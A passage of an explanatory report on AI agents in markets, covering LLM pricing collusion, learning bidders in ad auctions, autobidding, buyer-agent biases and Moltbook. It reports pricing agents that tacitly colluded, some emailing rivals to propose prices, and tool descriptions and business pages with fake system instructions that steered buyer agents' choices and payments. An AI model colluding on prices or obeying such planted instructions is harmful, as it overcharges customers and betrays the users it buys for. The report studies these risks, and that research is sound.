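By this measure, three sellers reached the full monopoly price and four did as well as two. Five sellers never settled on a common price, but the lowest of their final prices still averaged 15% above the competitive price. Adding rivals weakens collusion, but more slowly than the original comparison suggests.

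In *Who Leads and Who Collects*, Lee (2026) mixed models from different companies. Four sellers competed for 200 rounds, with 20 runs for each combination of models. The models were Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model, all from their developers' cheapest range. The table shows some of the results, for a market where the competitive price is $1.33 and the monopoly price is $2.05.

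| Sellers | Profit-gain index | Average price |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 0.79 | $1.91 |
| Four Gemini | 0.72 | $2.29 |
| Four DeepSeek | 0.24 | $1.51 |
| Four GPT | −0.15 | $2.62 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 0.92 | $2.08 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 0.73 | $1.82 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 0.33 | $1.56 |
| One of each | 0.02 | $1.41 |

The index is misleading for the four GPT agents, which earned less than competitive profits because their prices drifted so high that customers left. Only the market with one seller of each kind came close to the competitive price, and just 5 of its 20 runs settled.

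Mixing two models could raise or lower prices. Gemini always opened at $3.00, the highest average opening price of the four models, and prices then fell for about thirty rounds before roughly leveling off. Markets that included Gemini therefore tended to settle at higher prices. None of the two-model effects is statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any single result.

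Gemini didn't profit from leading. Two DeepSeek sellers charged an average of six cents less than their two Gemini rivals and earned more, and the Gemini sellers rarely responded to new price cuts. A regulator looking for the seller that gained the most would usually find a follower.

Differences between sellers do little to protect customers. When Keppo and colleagues repeated some of their tests with GPT-5-mini, pairs of agents that differed in patience or in access to data still charged 36% to 42% above the competitive price. That was less than the 57% premium charged by two patient agents with full data, but far more than the DeepSeek pairs had charged.

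### Telling agents not to collude

Results conflict on the simplest remedy, which is to instruct agents not to collude. When Keppo and colleagues told GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, most pairs charged about $1.04 for a product that cost them $1, well below even the competitive price. No owner would want to add an instruction that eliminates nearly all profit, and a regulator would have trouble checking that an owner had added it. In Garra's test, a written warning lowered prices but left them above the competitive level.

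In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) studied agents that chose how much of two products to supply. The agents colluded by dividing the products between them, and the researchers found no reliable benefit from a written ban. When separate software watched the public results and penalized signs of coordination under published rules, severe collusion fell from 50% of runs to 5.6%. The agents were still free to choose their quantities, so the improvement came from the penalties.

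Garra also tested expected damages, which grow with the amount by which a seller overcharges. If a regulator catches one overcharge in three and makes the seller repay three times the excess, each extra dollar of overcharge costs the seller one dollar on average, so overcharging is no longer profitable. Damages brought prices close to the competitive level and removed the difference between the two versions of the instructions. Adding a randomized seller lowered prices even more. Both remedies are easier to apply in a simulation, where the regulator knows the competitive price, than in a shop.

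A marketplace can also discourage collusion, because it decides which sellers customers see. Keppo and colleagues cite research on Q-learning sellers in which the platform steered demand towards whoever charged less. This makes a price cut more profitable, so high prices are harder to sustain.

### Petrol stations and Amazon

Language-model pricing is too new for good public data, although Delta Air Lines has announced that it uses generative AI to set some domestic fares. The best field evidence concerns older software. Assad and colleagues studied German petrol stations. According to Lee's summary of their 2024 paper, margins in places with two stations rose after both had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. Tacit collusion would produce this pattern, since one station can't sustain a high price alone. But stations don't announce what software they use, so the researchers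 had to infer adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour. They also can't tell from higher margins alone how the programs produced them.

Lee cites a 2022 study by Musolff that found repricing patterns on Amazon consistent with tacit collusion. Brown and MacKay offer a different explanation for some high prices. They showed in 2023 that prices rise for all sellers when some can change theirs faster than others. Since a fast rival can match any discount at once, prices can rise even if only one seller has sophisticated software.

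Field and laboratory results both show that pricing software can raise prices. The German results are also consistent with the idea that both sellers have to take part for this to happen. These results can't show that language models will do in real shops what GPT-4 did in a simulation.

Competition law generally prohibits collusion only when there is an agreement, so sellers that watch each other and independently keep their prices high usually don't break the law, even if customers pay as much as they would to a cartel. In an October 2026 paper, Lee describes it as still an open question whether the law can reach agents that collude without human intent. An agent that emails its rivals to propose a price, as some did in the vending-machine simulation, leaves more evidence of an agreement than one that only responds to their prices.

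Shared information is easier to act against. In 2026, the Federal Register published the US Justice Department's proposed settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords. The settlement targeted the use of competitors' nonpublic data in pricing algorithms. Keppo and colleagues think their result on unequal access to data supports this approach. It wouldn't help much with products whose prices are public, such as bootlaces sold online.

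### From prices to attention

Sellers that compete for attention would also profit from restraint, but the effect on readers depends on what the sellers cut. The two boot shops each spend $25 a day competing for $100, and each keeps $25. If both cut their spending to $5, they still split the $100 equally, and each keeps $45. Readers also gain if the shops cut padded pages, but they lose the test results if the shops stop testing boots in a stream. The shops earn the same either way, so profit gives an agent no reason to prefer cutting the padding.

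The number of rivals matters here, as it does for prices. If one of the two shops broke the truce, it would do best to spend about $17 that day and would earn $60. If the other shop would respond by returning to full spending for good, the truce would hold as long as *d* was at least 0.43. Ten sellers who each cut their spending by the same 80% would need a *d* of at least 0.79, because a seller who breaks the truce can take customers from nine others. Some contests have only a few rivals, such as a search for an unusual product or an auction for one advertising slot, where bidders may learn to keep their bids low. In a feed that chooses from thousands of posts, a truce is unlikely. Text is also easy to produce, so new sellers can join whenever the old ones hold back.

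Repeated contact is common in search, where the same pages compete for the same queries every day, and less common in a feed, where the posts keep changing.

The largest difference between pricing and posting is how easily rivals can detect a broken truce. A program can detect a price cut within seconds because a price is a single number. A rival's page is just as public, but it's hard to tell from the text whether a new quotation informs readers or is only there to raise the page's ranking. Hu's model omits this problem. If ten sellers noticed a broken truce only one time in ten, the required *d* would rise from 0.79 to 0.97. Many posting agents are in much the same position as the pricing agents that competed instead of colluding when they saw only summaries of their own results.

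Prices also give sellers an obvious point at which to stop competing. Lee's agents often settled on the same price to the cent, but there is no comparable figure for a moderate amount of exaggeration. In Tang and colleagues' experiments, the tool sellers could read all their rivals' descriptions, but nothing in the results shows that the more honest models held back for fear of retaliation. The Gemini 3.8 Flash sellers used the descriptions to copy the winners.

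On a marketplace, the same agent may set a product's price and write its description. Rivals can see and respond to a price cut much more easily than a misleading sentence, so agents are more likely to refrain from undercutting each other than from exaggerating. Customers could then face high prices and exaggerated descriptions from the same sellers, though none of these pricing experiments let agents both set prices and write descriptions.

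## What happens when agents bid against each other for ad space?

When the boot shop buys an ad, it bids against other advertisers, and software usually chooses the amount. *Efficiency of the First-Price Auction in the Autobidding World* (2022) cites a 2020 estimate that automated bidding agents accounted for more than 80% of online advertising traffic. A few advertisers may meet in thousands of auctions a day, so their agents have many chances to learn to keep their bids low.

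### Two ways to charge the winner

Suppose showing an ad to a particular reader is worth $1 to the boot shop and 50 cents to a rival. The higher bidder wins in both first-price and second-price auctions, but it pays its own bid in a first-price auction and the other bidder's bid in a second-price auction.

In a single second-price auction, the shop can't do better than bid $1, which is what the view is worth to it. Its bid only decides whether it wins, because the rival's bid sets the price. If the rival bids less than $1, a bid of $1 wins at a profit, while a lower bid would save nothing and might lose. If the rival bids $1.20, the shop could win only by paying 20 cents more than the view is worth. For the same reason, the rival bids what the view is worth to it, 50 cents, so the shop wins and pays 50 cents.

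In a first-price auction, a bid of $1 would leave no profit, so the shop bids less. If it knows the rival's value, it bids just over 50 cents, but usually it has to guess. When two bidders' values are equally likely to fall anywhere between $0 and $1, in equilibrium each bids half its value. The seller then earns 33 cents on average, the same as in a second-price auction. Economists call this revenue equivalence, and it suggests platforms needn't care which format they use.

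### Bidders that learn to stay low

First-price and second-price auctions can earn the seller different amounts when the bidders are learning programs. In *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022) had two Q-learning programs bid a million times for an item worth 1 to each of them. The programs could bid from 0.05 to 0.95 in steps of 0.05, and in theory both should bid 0.95 in either format. Over 1,000 runs, the seller earned an average of 0.95 per auction in the second-price format and only 0.24 in the first-price format.

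Unlike the pricing programs of Calvano and colleagues, these programs had no memory of the previous round, so they couldn't learn to punish a rival for bidding high. Their bids stayed low because raising them eventually left both programs earning less. If both bid 0.30, each wins half the time and earns (1 − 0.30)/2 = 0.35 per auction. When one tries 0.35, it wins every time and earns 0.65. The other now earns nothing and experiments until it also reaches 0.35. Each then earns only 0.325, less than at 0.30, and after more experimenting they tend to return to 0.30.

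A winner in a first-price auction saves money by lowering its bid to just above its rival's. In a second-price auction, a winner's own bid doesn't affect what it pays, so it has no such incentive to bid lower. Banchio and Skrzypacz tested several other explanations, including that the programs rarely find a profitable higher bid by chance, and the gap between the formats remained each time.

Competition returned when the programs received the lowest winning bid after each auction, because they could then calculate what every possible bid would have earned. If a rival bids 0.35, a program can calculate that 0.30 would have earned nothing, so it lowers its estimate of what 0.30 earns and has no reason to return to that bid. Bids rose to about 0.90. Google began giving bidders this information in 2019, when its exchange for display ads switched from second-price to first-price auctions.

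The language models in the pricing experiments, by contrast, competed harder when they couldn't see their rivals' prices, probably because they had used those prices to anticipate reactions. The Q-learning bidders used the winning bid only to correct the estimates for their own bids. Banchio and Skrzypacz warn that revealing the winning bid could backfire if bidders switch to programs that remember recent bids.

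The low bids also depend on the programs' settings. *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions* (Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner, 2024) reproduced the result and then varied the programs. The original programs start with an estimate of 100 for every bid, more than a bidder could earn, so that they try every bid. Programs that started from zero and never stopped experimenting reached the competitive bids, and programs that gave less weight to future profits came close. A Q-learning program also bid competitively against Exp3, a standard algorithm that adjusts the probability of each bid. Most other pairings of common algorithms also bid competitively, but a few that included UCB, which had also kept prices high in the pricing tests, earned the seller less.

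When bids stay low, advertisers gain at the expense of the exchange and the websites whose space it sells. But low bids seem to require particular software on both sides.

### Lying to one's own agent

Second-price auctions can also earn less than they should. *Auctions between Regret-Minimizing Agents* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021) studies multiplicative-weights agents, which keep a weight for every possible bid and choose bids in proportion to those weights. After each auction, an agent adjusts each weight according to what that bid would have earned. The owner tells the agent what a win is worth, and the agent never bids more.

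In one simulation, a win is worth 1 to one owner and 0.5 to the other. The higher-value owner's agent soon learns that bids of 0.5 or less sometimes lose while higher bids always win, so it stops making low bids. The other agent then loses whatever it bids. Since all its bids earn nothing, its weights stop changing, and its bids remain spread between 0 and 0.5. The winner pays the losing bid, which averages about 0.27, compared with the textbook price of 0.50.

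An owner can exploit this by misreporting to its agent what a win is worth. Suppose a win is worth 0.4 to the boot shop and 0.5 to its rival. If the shop reports 0.4, it almost always loses. If it reports 1, its agent takes the stronger role, wins and pays about 0.27, for a profit of 0.13 per view. The ad space then goes to the advertiser that values it less.

In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, so the stronger agent has a reason to bid lower. But whenever it bids below the weaker owner's reported value, the weaker agent can win at a profit, so it keeps learning to bid higher. The winner ends up paying about the weaker owner's reported value. Kolumbus and Nisan prove this for a broad class of algorithms that rarely choose bids that have done poorly in the past, provided that the bidding stabilizes.

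The owner who reports the higher value therefore wins and pays the lower reported value. This is in effect a second-price auction with the reports as bids, so owners do best by reporting their true values. If the shop reports 1 instead of its true value of 0.4, it wins views at 0.5 each and loses 0.1 on each one.

A different auction format earned more in each set of simulations. Among the Q-learning programs, the second-price auction earned about four times as much as the first-price auction. With multiplicative weights, the first-price auction earned nearly twice as much as the second-price auction. One likely reason is that the Q-learning bidders had equal values, so neither could end up always losing. Another is that multiplicative-weights agents learn what every bid would have earned, the same information that restored competition among the Q-learning programs.

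Honest reporting is no longer an owner's best strategy when the platform sells several slots at once, as search engines do. Kolumbus and Nisan examined a first-price auction for two slots, where the lower slot gets half as many clicks as the upper one. When two equally matched owners report honestly, the platform collects 31% of the total value. When they report strategically, one exaggerates its value as much as it can, the other understates its value somewhat, and the platform's share falls to 11%.

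Owners don't always gain when they all misreport to their agents. In the companion paper *How and Why to Manipulate Your Own Agent* (Kolumbus and Nisan, 2021), two firms use agents to decide how much of a product to make. Each firm can gain by understating its costs to its own agent, which leads that agent to produce more and the rival's agent to produce less. When both firms do this, both agents overproduce, and in the paper's example each firm earns 28% less than if both had been honest. Customers benefit because the price falls from 0.67 to 0.60.

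### Software with a target

The bidders in these auctions try to maximize profit, but many advertisers can't say what a view is worth in dollars. With autobidding, an advertiser states a goal and a limit, and software turns them into a bid for each auction. Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, a survey by researchers at Google, describe three common products:

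- Budget optimization buys as many clicks as possible for a daily budget.
- Target cost per acquisition buys as many sales or sign-ups as possible while keeping their average cost under a stated amount.
- Target return on ad spend also takes into account how much each sale is worth.

In a second-price auction, the best way to bid is to predict the value of each view and multiply every prediction by the same number. The bidding software raises this number when it is under its limit and lowers it when it has overspent.

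An agent of this kind may deliberately pay more for a view than it is worth. Say an advertiser demands at least a dollar of value per dollar spent, and its agent has bought ten $1 views for 50 cents each. The $5 surplus can cover the loss on ten more $1 views at $1.50 each. The agent has then spent $20 on $20 of value, which meets the requirement, and the advertiser has twice as many views but no profit.

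Overpaying can also send ads to the wrong people. Suppose one view is worth $1 to the boot shop and nothing to anyone else, while a second is worth $1 to a raincoat seller but only 10 cents to the boot shop. The shop's agent gets the first view free because nobody else bids. If its multiplier is 12, it bids $1.20 for the second view and wins, paying the raincoat seller's bid of $1. It has spent $1 on $1.10 of value, which is within its limit. The raincoat seller can't outbid the shop, because it would have to pay $1.20 for a view worth $1 to it.

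The two advertisers get $1.10 of value from views that could have been worth $2. The platform earns $1 instead of the 10 cents it would have earned if both had bid their true values. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, the loss at an equilibrium between such agents can approach half of the best possible value but can't exceed it.

First-price auctions avoid this loss if each agent uses a single multiplier for all its bids. The agent then pays that multiple of the value it receives, so a target of one dollar of value per dollar spent keeps the multiplier at 1. Every agent bids its full value, and each view goes to the agent that values it most. If agents can use different multipliers for different views, the auction can again lose up to half the value.

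Advertisers may also have reasons to misstate their targets and budgets. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) cites numerical examples in which advertisers might gain by doing so in second-price auctions.

Some bidding software maximizes return on investment, meaning profit divided by spending. A $1 view bought for 10 cents returns 900%, and the same view bought for 50 cents returns 100%, so this software prefers to win rarely and cheaply. Bichler and colleagues argue that the measure is widespread because advertisers use it to compare the firms that bid for them. For a first-price auction with two such bidders, values spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a minimum price *r*, they derive the equilibrium bid for a view worth *v*:

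bid = v / (1 + ln(v/r))

In a first-price auction with a minimum price of 5 cents, a bidder offers 25 cents for a view worth $1 to it, while a profit maximizer would offer about 50 cents. In a second-price auction, both would bid the full $1. The seller earns about 18 cents on average in the first-price auction and 34 cents in the second-price auction, though the gap narrows as more bidders join.

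Bichler and colleagues report that some exchanges lost a lot of revenue after switching to first-price auctions, and that some studies found lower bids. Tacit collusion could explain this, but so could bidders that pursue return on investment without colluding. Researchers can't easily tell which from field data, because they don't know what each view was worth to the advertisers. Exchanges also switched at different times, while the economy and the season were changing prices.

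### Bids that never settle

Many of these results describe an equilibrium, but agents that keep adjusting their multipliers may never reach it. In *Complex Dynamics in Autobidding Systems*, Paes Leme, Piliouras and colleagues (2024) found that two agents can have two stable outcomes, and which one they reach depends on where they start. With three agents, bids can cycle forever. For instance, higher bids from the first agent could raise the second's costs and make it bid less. The third could then bid more, forcing the first to cut back.

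*Chaos in Autobidding Auctions* (Anagnostides, Gemp and colleagues, 2026) shows that bids can also be chaotic, meaning that a tiny difference at the start grows until long-range forecasts are useless. When agents adjust their bids continuously, a carefully arranged market can imitate an electronic circuit known to be chaotic. When they adjust in large steps, two agents and two items are enough to produce chaos. These mathematical results show what can happen, but they don't show that any real ad market is chaotic.

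Unstable bidding need not waste much more value than stable bidding. Anagnostides and colleagues cite proofs that closely related bidding methods secure at least half of the best possible value even if the bids never settle. Instability may be a bigger problem for an individual advertiser that wants to predict its costs or tell whether a new campaign worked.

### One agency, several clients

Advertisers often hire an agency to bid for them, and the agency may have several clients who want the same view. For example, three clients might value it at 90, 80 and 50 cents, while the best outside bid is 40 cents. If all three bid their values in a second-price auction, the first client wins and pays 80 cents. If the agency submits only the first client's bid, that client pays 40 cents.

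*On the Coordination of Value-Maximizing Bidders* (Guan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this rule for autobidders that need at least a dollar of value for each dollar spent. It proves that, for clients with similar values and a common family of bidding algorithms, the rule never reduces the group's total value in the long run. The rule also makes each client's return target easier to meet if the group is strong enough compared with outside bidders. A group of four is strong enough when the clients' values and the outside bids are all spread evenly between 0 and 1. In a weaker group, the rule can hurt clients that use certain algorithms, because the one remaining bidder may overpay to beat a strong outsider.

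The lower prices reduce the platform's revenue. An advertiser that applies the rule to its own campaigns stops bidding against itself, but an agency that applies it to competing clients is running what economists would call a cartel. Guan and colleagues cite research that has observed coordinated bidding in real ad auctions, so there is more field evidence for this risk than for tacit collusion between learning bidders.

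### Language models as bidders

A language model can bid without a training period, but it may bid badly. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) compared five models with people in laboratory auctions. In second-price auctions, people tend to bid more than an item is worth to them, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did the same. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and the small Llama 3 model mostly bid less than the item was worth, which saves their owners no money and loses auctions they would have wanted to win. GPT-5-mini, the only one of the five that reasons at length before answering, followed the theoretically optimal strategy almost exactly, and newer models probably would too. The study didn't look for collusion, so it doesn't show whether such models would learn to keep their bids low, as GPT-4 learned to keep prices high.

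Language models may also bid for places in other language models' answers. *Beyond Independent Values* (Sheng and Guo, 2026) reports that sponsored suggestions are moving into the answers of assistants such as ChatGPT and Perplexity, and proposes a way to auction them. If someone asks for hiking boots for an October trip to the Alps, every boot brand can see that this person is ready to buy, so the brands' bids should rise together. A high bid from one brand then suggests that showing this person an ad is worth a lot to the others too, and the platform can charge the winner more. Bidders still do best by bidding honestly, because the winner pays the lowest bid that would have won.

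Sheng and Guo tested the auction with GPT-4o mini bidding for invented outdoor brands. With two brands, it earned 37.8 cents per slot, compared with 28.4 for a plain second-price auction and 35.6 for a second-price auction with a well-chosen minimum price. Adding a minimum price to the plain auction therefore produced most of the improvement.

The outcome also depends on how advertisers instruct their agents. When agents were told to judge the conversation, their bids were strongly correlated (0.78). When they were told to calculate, the correlation fell to 0.06, and the new auction earned less than the one with a minimum price.

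This auction design was tested in a simulation, so it doesn't show how any assistant sold ads in 2026. Sheng and Guo point out that no public dataset contains several advertisers' real bids for the same opportunity, so outside researchers can't check whether those bids move together.

The experiment also measures what the winning brand and the platform gain, but not whether the boots suit the person who asked. An ad can waste the user's time or lead to a bad purchase. Aggarwal and colleagues cite a proof that once these harms are counted, a standard auction between autobidders can lose almost all of the value it could have created. Suitable minimum prices limit the loss, but the platform needs to know how much its ads harm the people who see them.

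## What changes when the audience is itself an AI agent?

When an AI assistant does the shopping, the buyer may never see the ad or the shop's page. Told to buy waterproof hiking boots for less than $150, the assistant sends a query to a store, gets back a list, reads a line or two about each pair and buys one. In experiments, assistants seldom open every page, question every seller and come back to compare, although software could do all this without getting bored.

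### What moves a buyer agent

Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025), in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, built a mock store to measure what affects which product an AI agent picks. The agent saw a screenshot of eight products in two rows of four and was told to pick one that would suit a typical person. The researchers generated 500 versions of the page for each of eight kinds of product, from staplers to washing machines. They randomly varied each product's position, price, rating, number of reviews and tags such as "Sponsored", so that they could separate the effects of these features from the effect of a better product.

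The table shows the researchers' estimates of how often an agent would choose a product after a single change, if it would have chosen that product 10% of the time without the change.

| Change | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves from the bottom row to the top | 27% | 24% | 14% |
| Gets the store's "Overall Pick" tag | 24% | 20% | 43% |
| Rating rises by 0.1 stars | 15% | 20% | 16% |
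| Price falls by 10% | 12% | 12% | 12% |
| Gets a "Sponsored" tag | 9% | 8% | 8% |
| Gets an "Only a few left" tag | 9% | 9% | 7% |

With Claude and GPT-4.1, moving up one row could make up for roughly doubling a product's price. An ad can therefore still be worthwhile with these agents, because the "Sponsored" tag loses a few sales but the better position can add many more.

GPT-4.1 favoured the first column, Claude the middle two and Gemini the two on the right. Favouring the top row might be sensible if stores put their best products there, but that can't explain these column preferences. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference, and the bias remained when they received a plain ranked list instead of a screenshot.

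The models also differed in which products they chose. Claude chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, compared with about 25% for the other two. Some brands of stapler never sold. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model switched from favouring the bottom row to favouring the top. A shop could lose customers overnight from such an update, even if neither it nor its rivals had changed anything.

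These are 2025 models, and newer ones may weigh position differently.

### Taking the first offer

*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) simulated a market in which agents could ask questions, unlike those in the mock store. Buyer agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, exchanged messages with the businesses' own agents, received offers and paid. A purchase had value to the customer only if it met every requirement, such as the right dish and a parking space.

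GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result for customers when researchers gave them the three best matches. When agents had to search for themselves, customers' total gain fell as the number of search results rose from 3 to 100. The drop was 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on its minimal reasoning setting, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

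They also tended to accept whichever offer arrived first. Across models and markets, they chose the first offer 60% to 100% of the time and almost never chose the third. Even GPT-4.1, the least biased model, chose the first contractor's offer 60% of the time and the third 13%. Bansal and colleagues suspect that this is why longer lists do harm, since an agent that contacts more unsuitable businesses is more likely to get a bad offer first.

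The more the offers differ, the more this costs a customer. If sellers' prices for the same boots are spread evenly between $80 and $120, an agent that takes the first offer pays an average of $100, one that compares three offers pays $90, and one that compares ten pays about $84. Sellers would also have less reason to cut prices or improve their boots than to answer faster. This could become another arms race, because speed would give them no advantage once they all answered instantly.

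Order in the search results mattered much less here than in the mock store. GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash chose each of three identical businesses about equally often, wherever it appeared in the list. The most likely reason is that the agents could talk to the businesses before choosing, so the order of the replies replaced the order of the list. A small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, still had a strong bias, but towards the business listed last.

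### A sentence with nothing in it

Wording can sway an agent even when it carries no information. In *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs*, Faghih, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave models a task and two copies of the tool it required. The description of one copy had an extra sentence saying that the tool was "the most effective function for this purpose" and that the model should use it whenever possible. GPT-4.1 used that copy correctly in 78% of cases and the plain copy in 11%. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, the figures were 67% and 9%.

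The researchers ran every comparison in both orders because order alone has a large effect. When the two tools had the same description, GPT-4.1 used the first in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, and Qwen never used the second correctly.

Other additions worked on one model but not the other. Saying that Google had developed the tool made GPT-4.1 use it 1.4 times as often as the plain copy, but had no effect on Qwen.

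These gains also shrink when rivals edit their own descriptions. On average across ten models, the assertive sentence beat a plain description by 82% to 7%. It narrowly lost, by 37% to 38%, to a description that combined several of these edits.

Agents that hire other agents have a similar problem. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) points out that an agent looking for help with a task such as a contract review sees only the claims in each candidate's description, so good providers may leave, as in Akerlof's market for used cars.

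### Have sellers started writing for agents?

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, looked for signs of this on Etsy, a marketplace for independent sellers. They obtained over six million listings, about a million of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022.

They had GPT-5-mini decide whether to select or pass over each listing in a large sample. Then they trained smaller models to predict those decisions from the text, one for listings from before the release and one for later listings. They kept equal numbers of selected and rejected listings, so a model that couldn't see the text could only guess, with a probability of one half. If *p* is the probability that the trained model gave to the decision GPT-5-mini actually made, the listing's score in bits is

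score = log₂(*p*) − log₂(1/2) = 1 + log₂(*p*)

A listing scores 1 if its text makes the decision certain and 0 if its text doesn't help. The average rose from 0.645 before ChatGPT to 0.788 afterwards, corresponding to a rise in the typical *p* from 78% to 86%. The rise of 0.143 bits is 40% of the largest possible. These figures are based on about 20,000 listings, because the researchers worked with samples and used most of each sample for training.

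The score measures how predictable the agent's decision is, and a predictable decision can be a rejection. The words "scarce" and "junk" both raised the score, while "cheery" and "radiance" lowered it. The rise therefore doesn't show that listings became more attractive to agents.

Frey and Ethayarajh ruled out several simple explanations. Having GPT-5-mini rewrite old listings raised the score by only 0.018 bits, and a detector judged fewer than 4% of the newer listings to be mostly AI-written. Drug labels, which follow official templates, showed no rise over the same period. The increase was still 0.117 bits after they controlled for price, reviews, ratings and discounts. They also asked 525 people how well a stranger could guess their reaction to a listing from its text, and found no significant difference between old and new listings.

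The effect was 0.38 bits for pet supplies, 0.29 for clothing and 0.25 for electronics, but close to zero for art and collectibles and for books, films and music. *The Quiet Rewrite*, a summary from the researchers' business school, Chicago Booth, suggests that sellers held back where buyers dislike AI. That is possible, but weddings also showed no clear effect, and nobody has shown that wedding shoppers mind AI more than pet owners do. The figures also depend on which model made the decisions. These come from Google's Gemma, and with GPT-5-mini the effects were weakly positive.

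The timing is suggestive at best. The score jumped in early 2023, fell until early 2024, and rose again around the launch of ChatGPT Search. Frey and Ethayarajh think sellers may have lost interest when they realized that ChatGPT could draw only on old listings, and regained it when ChatGPT Search could read live ones. But the uncertainty ranges for these periods overlap, and the first jump came when few people could have been shopping through an AI agent.

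Frey and Ethayarajh acknowledge that they can't show that ChatGPT caused the change or that sellers intended it. Sellers may simply have copied successful listings. The mix of goods may also have changed in ways the controls missed. The researchers collected all the listings in November 2025, so the older ones include only those that had stayed on the site for at least three years. The study is good evidence that newer listings are easier for a language model to sort, but weak evidence about why.

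### Who pays for the page an agent reads?

Etsy earns money when an agent buys something, but a site funded by advertising may earn nothing from an agent's visit. In Hasan's model, the price of every view falls as agents' share of the traffic grows, because advertisers can't tell which views are human.

Suppose a hiking site gets a million visits a month and advertisers would pay one cent for a human view. Without agents, it earns $10,000 a month. If agents make 30% of the visits, each view sells for 0.7 cents and the site earns $7,000. If the site costs $6,000 a month to run, it loses money once agents make more than 40% of the visits. Hasan proves that, under similar assumptions, even the most resilient site fails when agents' share of traffic gets high enough.

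Blocking the agents lowers the site's revenue in this model. If none of their users return in person, the site has 700,000 views left to sell. Advertisers still pay only 0.7 cents per view because they can't verify that these visitors are human, so the site earns $4,900. If half of the users return, it earns $5,950. If advertisers could verify the visitors, the site would earn $7,000 and $8,500 respectively, so the case against blocking depends on their being unable to do so.

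Hasan calls this an "attention lemons" problem, after Akerlof's used cars, but advertisers' uncertainty about which views are human explains only the low price per view. The site loses money because people have stopped visiting. Even if advertisers could recognize every agent and the site didn't block any, they would pay a full cent for each of the 700,000 human views, and the site would earn the same $7,000.

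Users ignore this loss when they send an agent, so they do it too often. If a human view is worth one cent and the AI company earns 0.4 cents from each delegated visit, a fee of 0.6 cents per visit would correct this. Hasan also concludes that a site always does best by charging agents a toll, which follows almost directly from the assumption that agents will pay and keep coming. That assumption may hold for a scientific journal with a paper nobody else has, but not for a site with one of fifty guides to hiking boots.

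The model uses no data, and it assumes that a view by any agent is worthless. Hasan acknowledges that shopping agents could be an exception, and products in better positions did sell more to such agents in Allouah and colleagues' store. A person also still reads what the agent reports. *Towards an Agent-First Web* (2026) proposes that sites attach ads to their content, that assistants show these ads beside their answers, and that the sites get paid. It concedes that AI companies have little reason to show other people's ads when they could sell their own.

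### Fewer human weaknesses, or one shared weakness?

Agents may be immune to some tricks that work on people. A warning that only a few items were left didn't help sellers in the mock store. Bansal and colleagues had some businesses claim fake awards, invent reviews or spread scare stories about rivals' food. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly reacted to any of this, and GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly resisted it too. GPT-4o and two small open-weight models were much easier to fool, and often sent all their payments to a business whose description contained fake system instructions.

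Agents that run on the same model are likely to make the same mistakes, whereas people differ in what fools them. Suppose each trick a seller tries has a 10% chance of working. A trick would win about 100 of 1,000 people who react independently. If the buyers were 1,000 copies of one model that all react alike, it would win either all of them or none, which is still 100 on average. But the seller can keep trying. After 20 different tricks, the chance of having found one that wins all 1,000 copies is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%, while the best of 20 tricks on people would win only about 120. The seller can also test tricks privately on the same model before changing its page.

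Real agents aren't this uniform, but one of Allouah and colleagues' experiments shows a similar pattern. They gave a language model information on how well a product's rivals sold and had it rewrite that product's description. The new text made no significant difference in three quarters of the tests, but it sometimes had a large effect in the rest. One mousepad's share of GPT-4.1's purchases rose by 22 percentage points. Only one seller rewrote its text in each test, so these gains would probably shrink if its rivals did the same.

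Using several models would limit the damage from some tricks, such as mentioning Google, but not from the assertive sentence, which worked well on average across ten models. A model update can remove a weakness for every user at once, but it can also create a new one, as the change in Gemini's preferred row shows.

The second expectation has more support so far. The better models in these tests resisted many tricks aimed at people, but order and empty wording still swayed some of them. None of these experiments tested people and agents on the same page, so they can't show which shops better. Users can make their agents less predictable to sellers by saying what they want. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to prioritize price, the agents gave more weight to price and less to the "Overall Pick" tag, though position still affected their choices.

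## How do large populations of agents divide attention on a shared feed?

On a social feed, thousands of agents read and vote on the same posts, and each agent's votes affect what the others see next. The largest public example is Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that launched in late January 2026.

### How Moltbook works

Moltbook resembles Reddit. Agents post in topic-based communities, comment, reply, and vote posts up or down, and the feed can rank posts by their votes. People can watch but have no button for posting. The agents run on OpenClaw, an open-source program that stays on its owner's computer and carries out tasks. According to *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026), an owner installs Moltbook as an add-on, and the agent then downloads a checklist from the site every 30 minutes and works through it. The agent looks at the feed, may comment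 or post, and stops until the next round.

*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (De Marzo, Marin and Garcia, 2026) covers almost 4.2 million posts and 19.6 million comments from Moltbook's first eight months. The number of active agents peaked at about 124,000 a week during the launch and later fell by more than 90%. Meta bought the site in March, according to Fortune's *Meta transformed social networking for humans, now it’s acquiring Moltbook* (2026). In early October, agents were still publishing about 10,000 posts a day, but only a few dozen new agents were joining each day.

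### Who gets the upvotes

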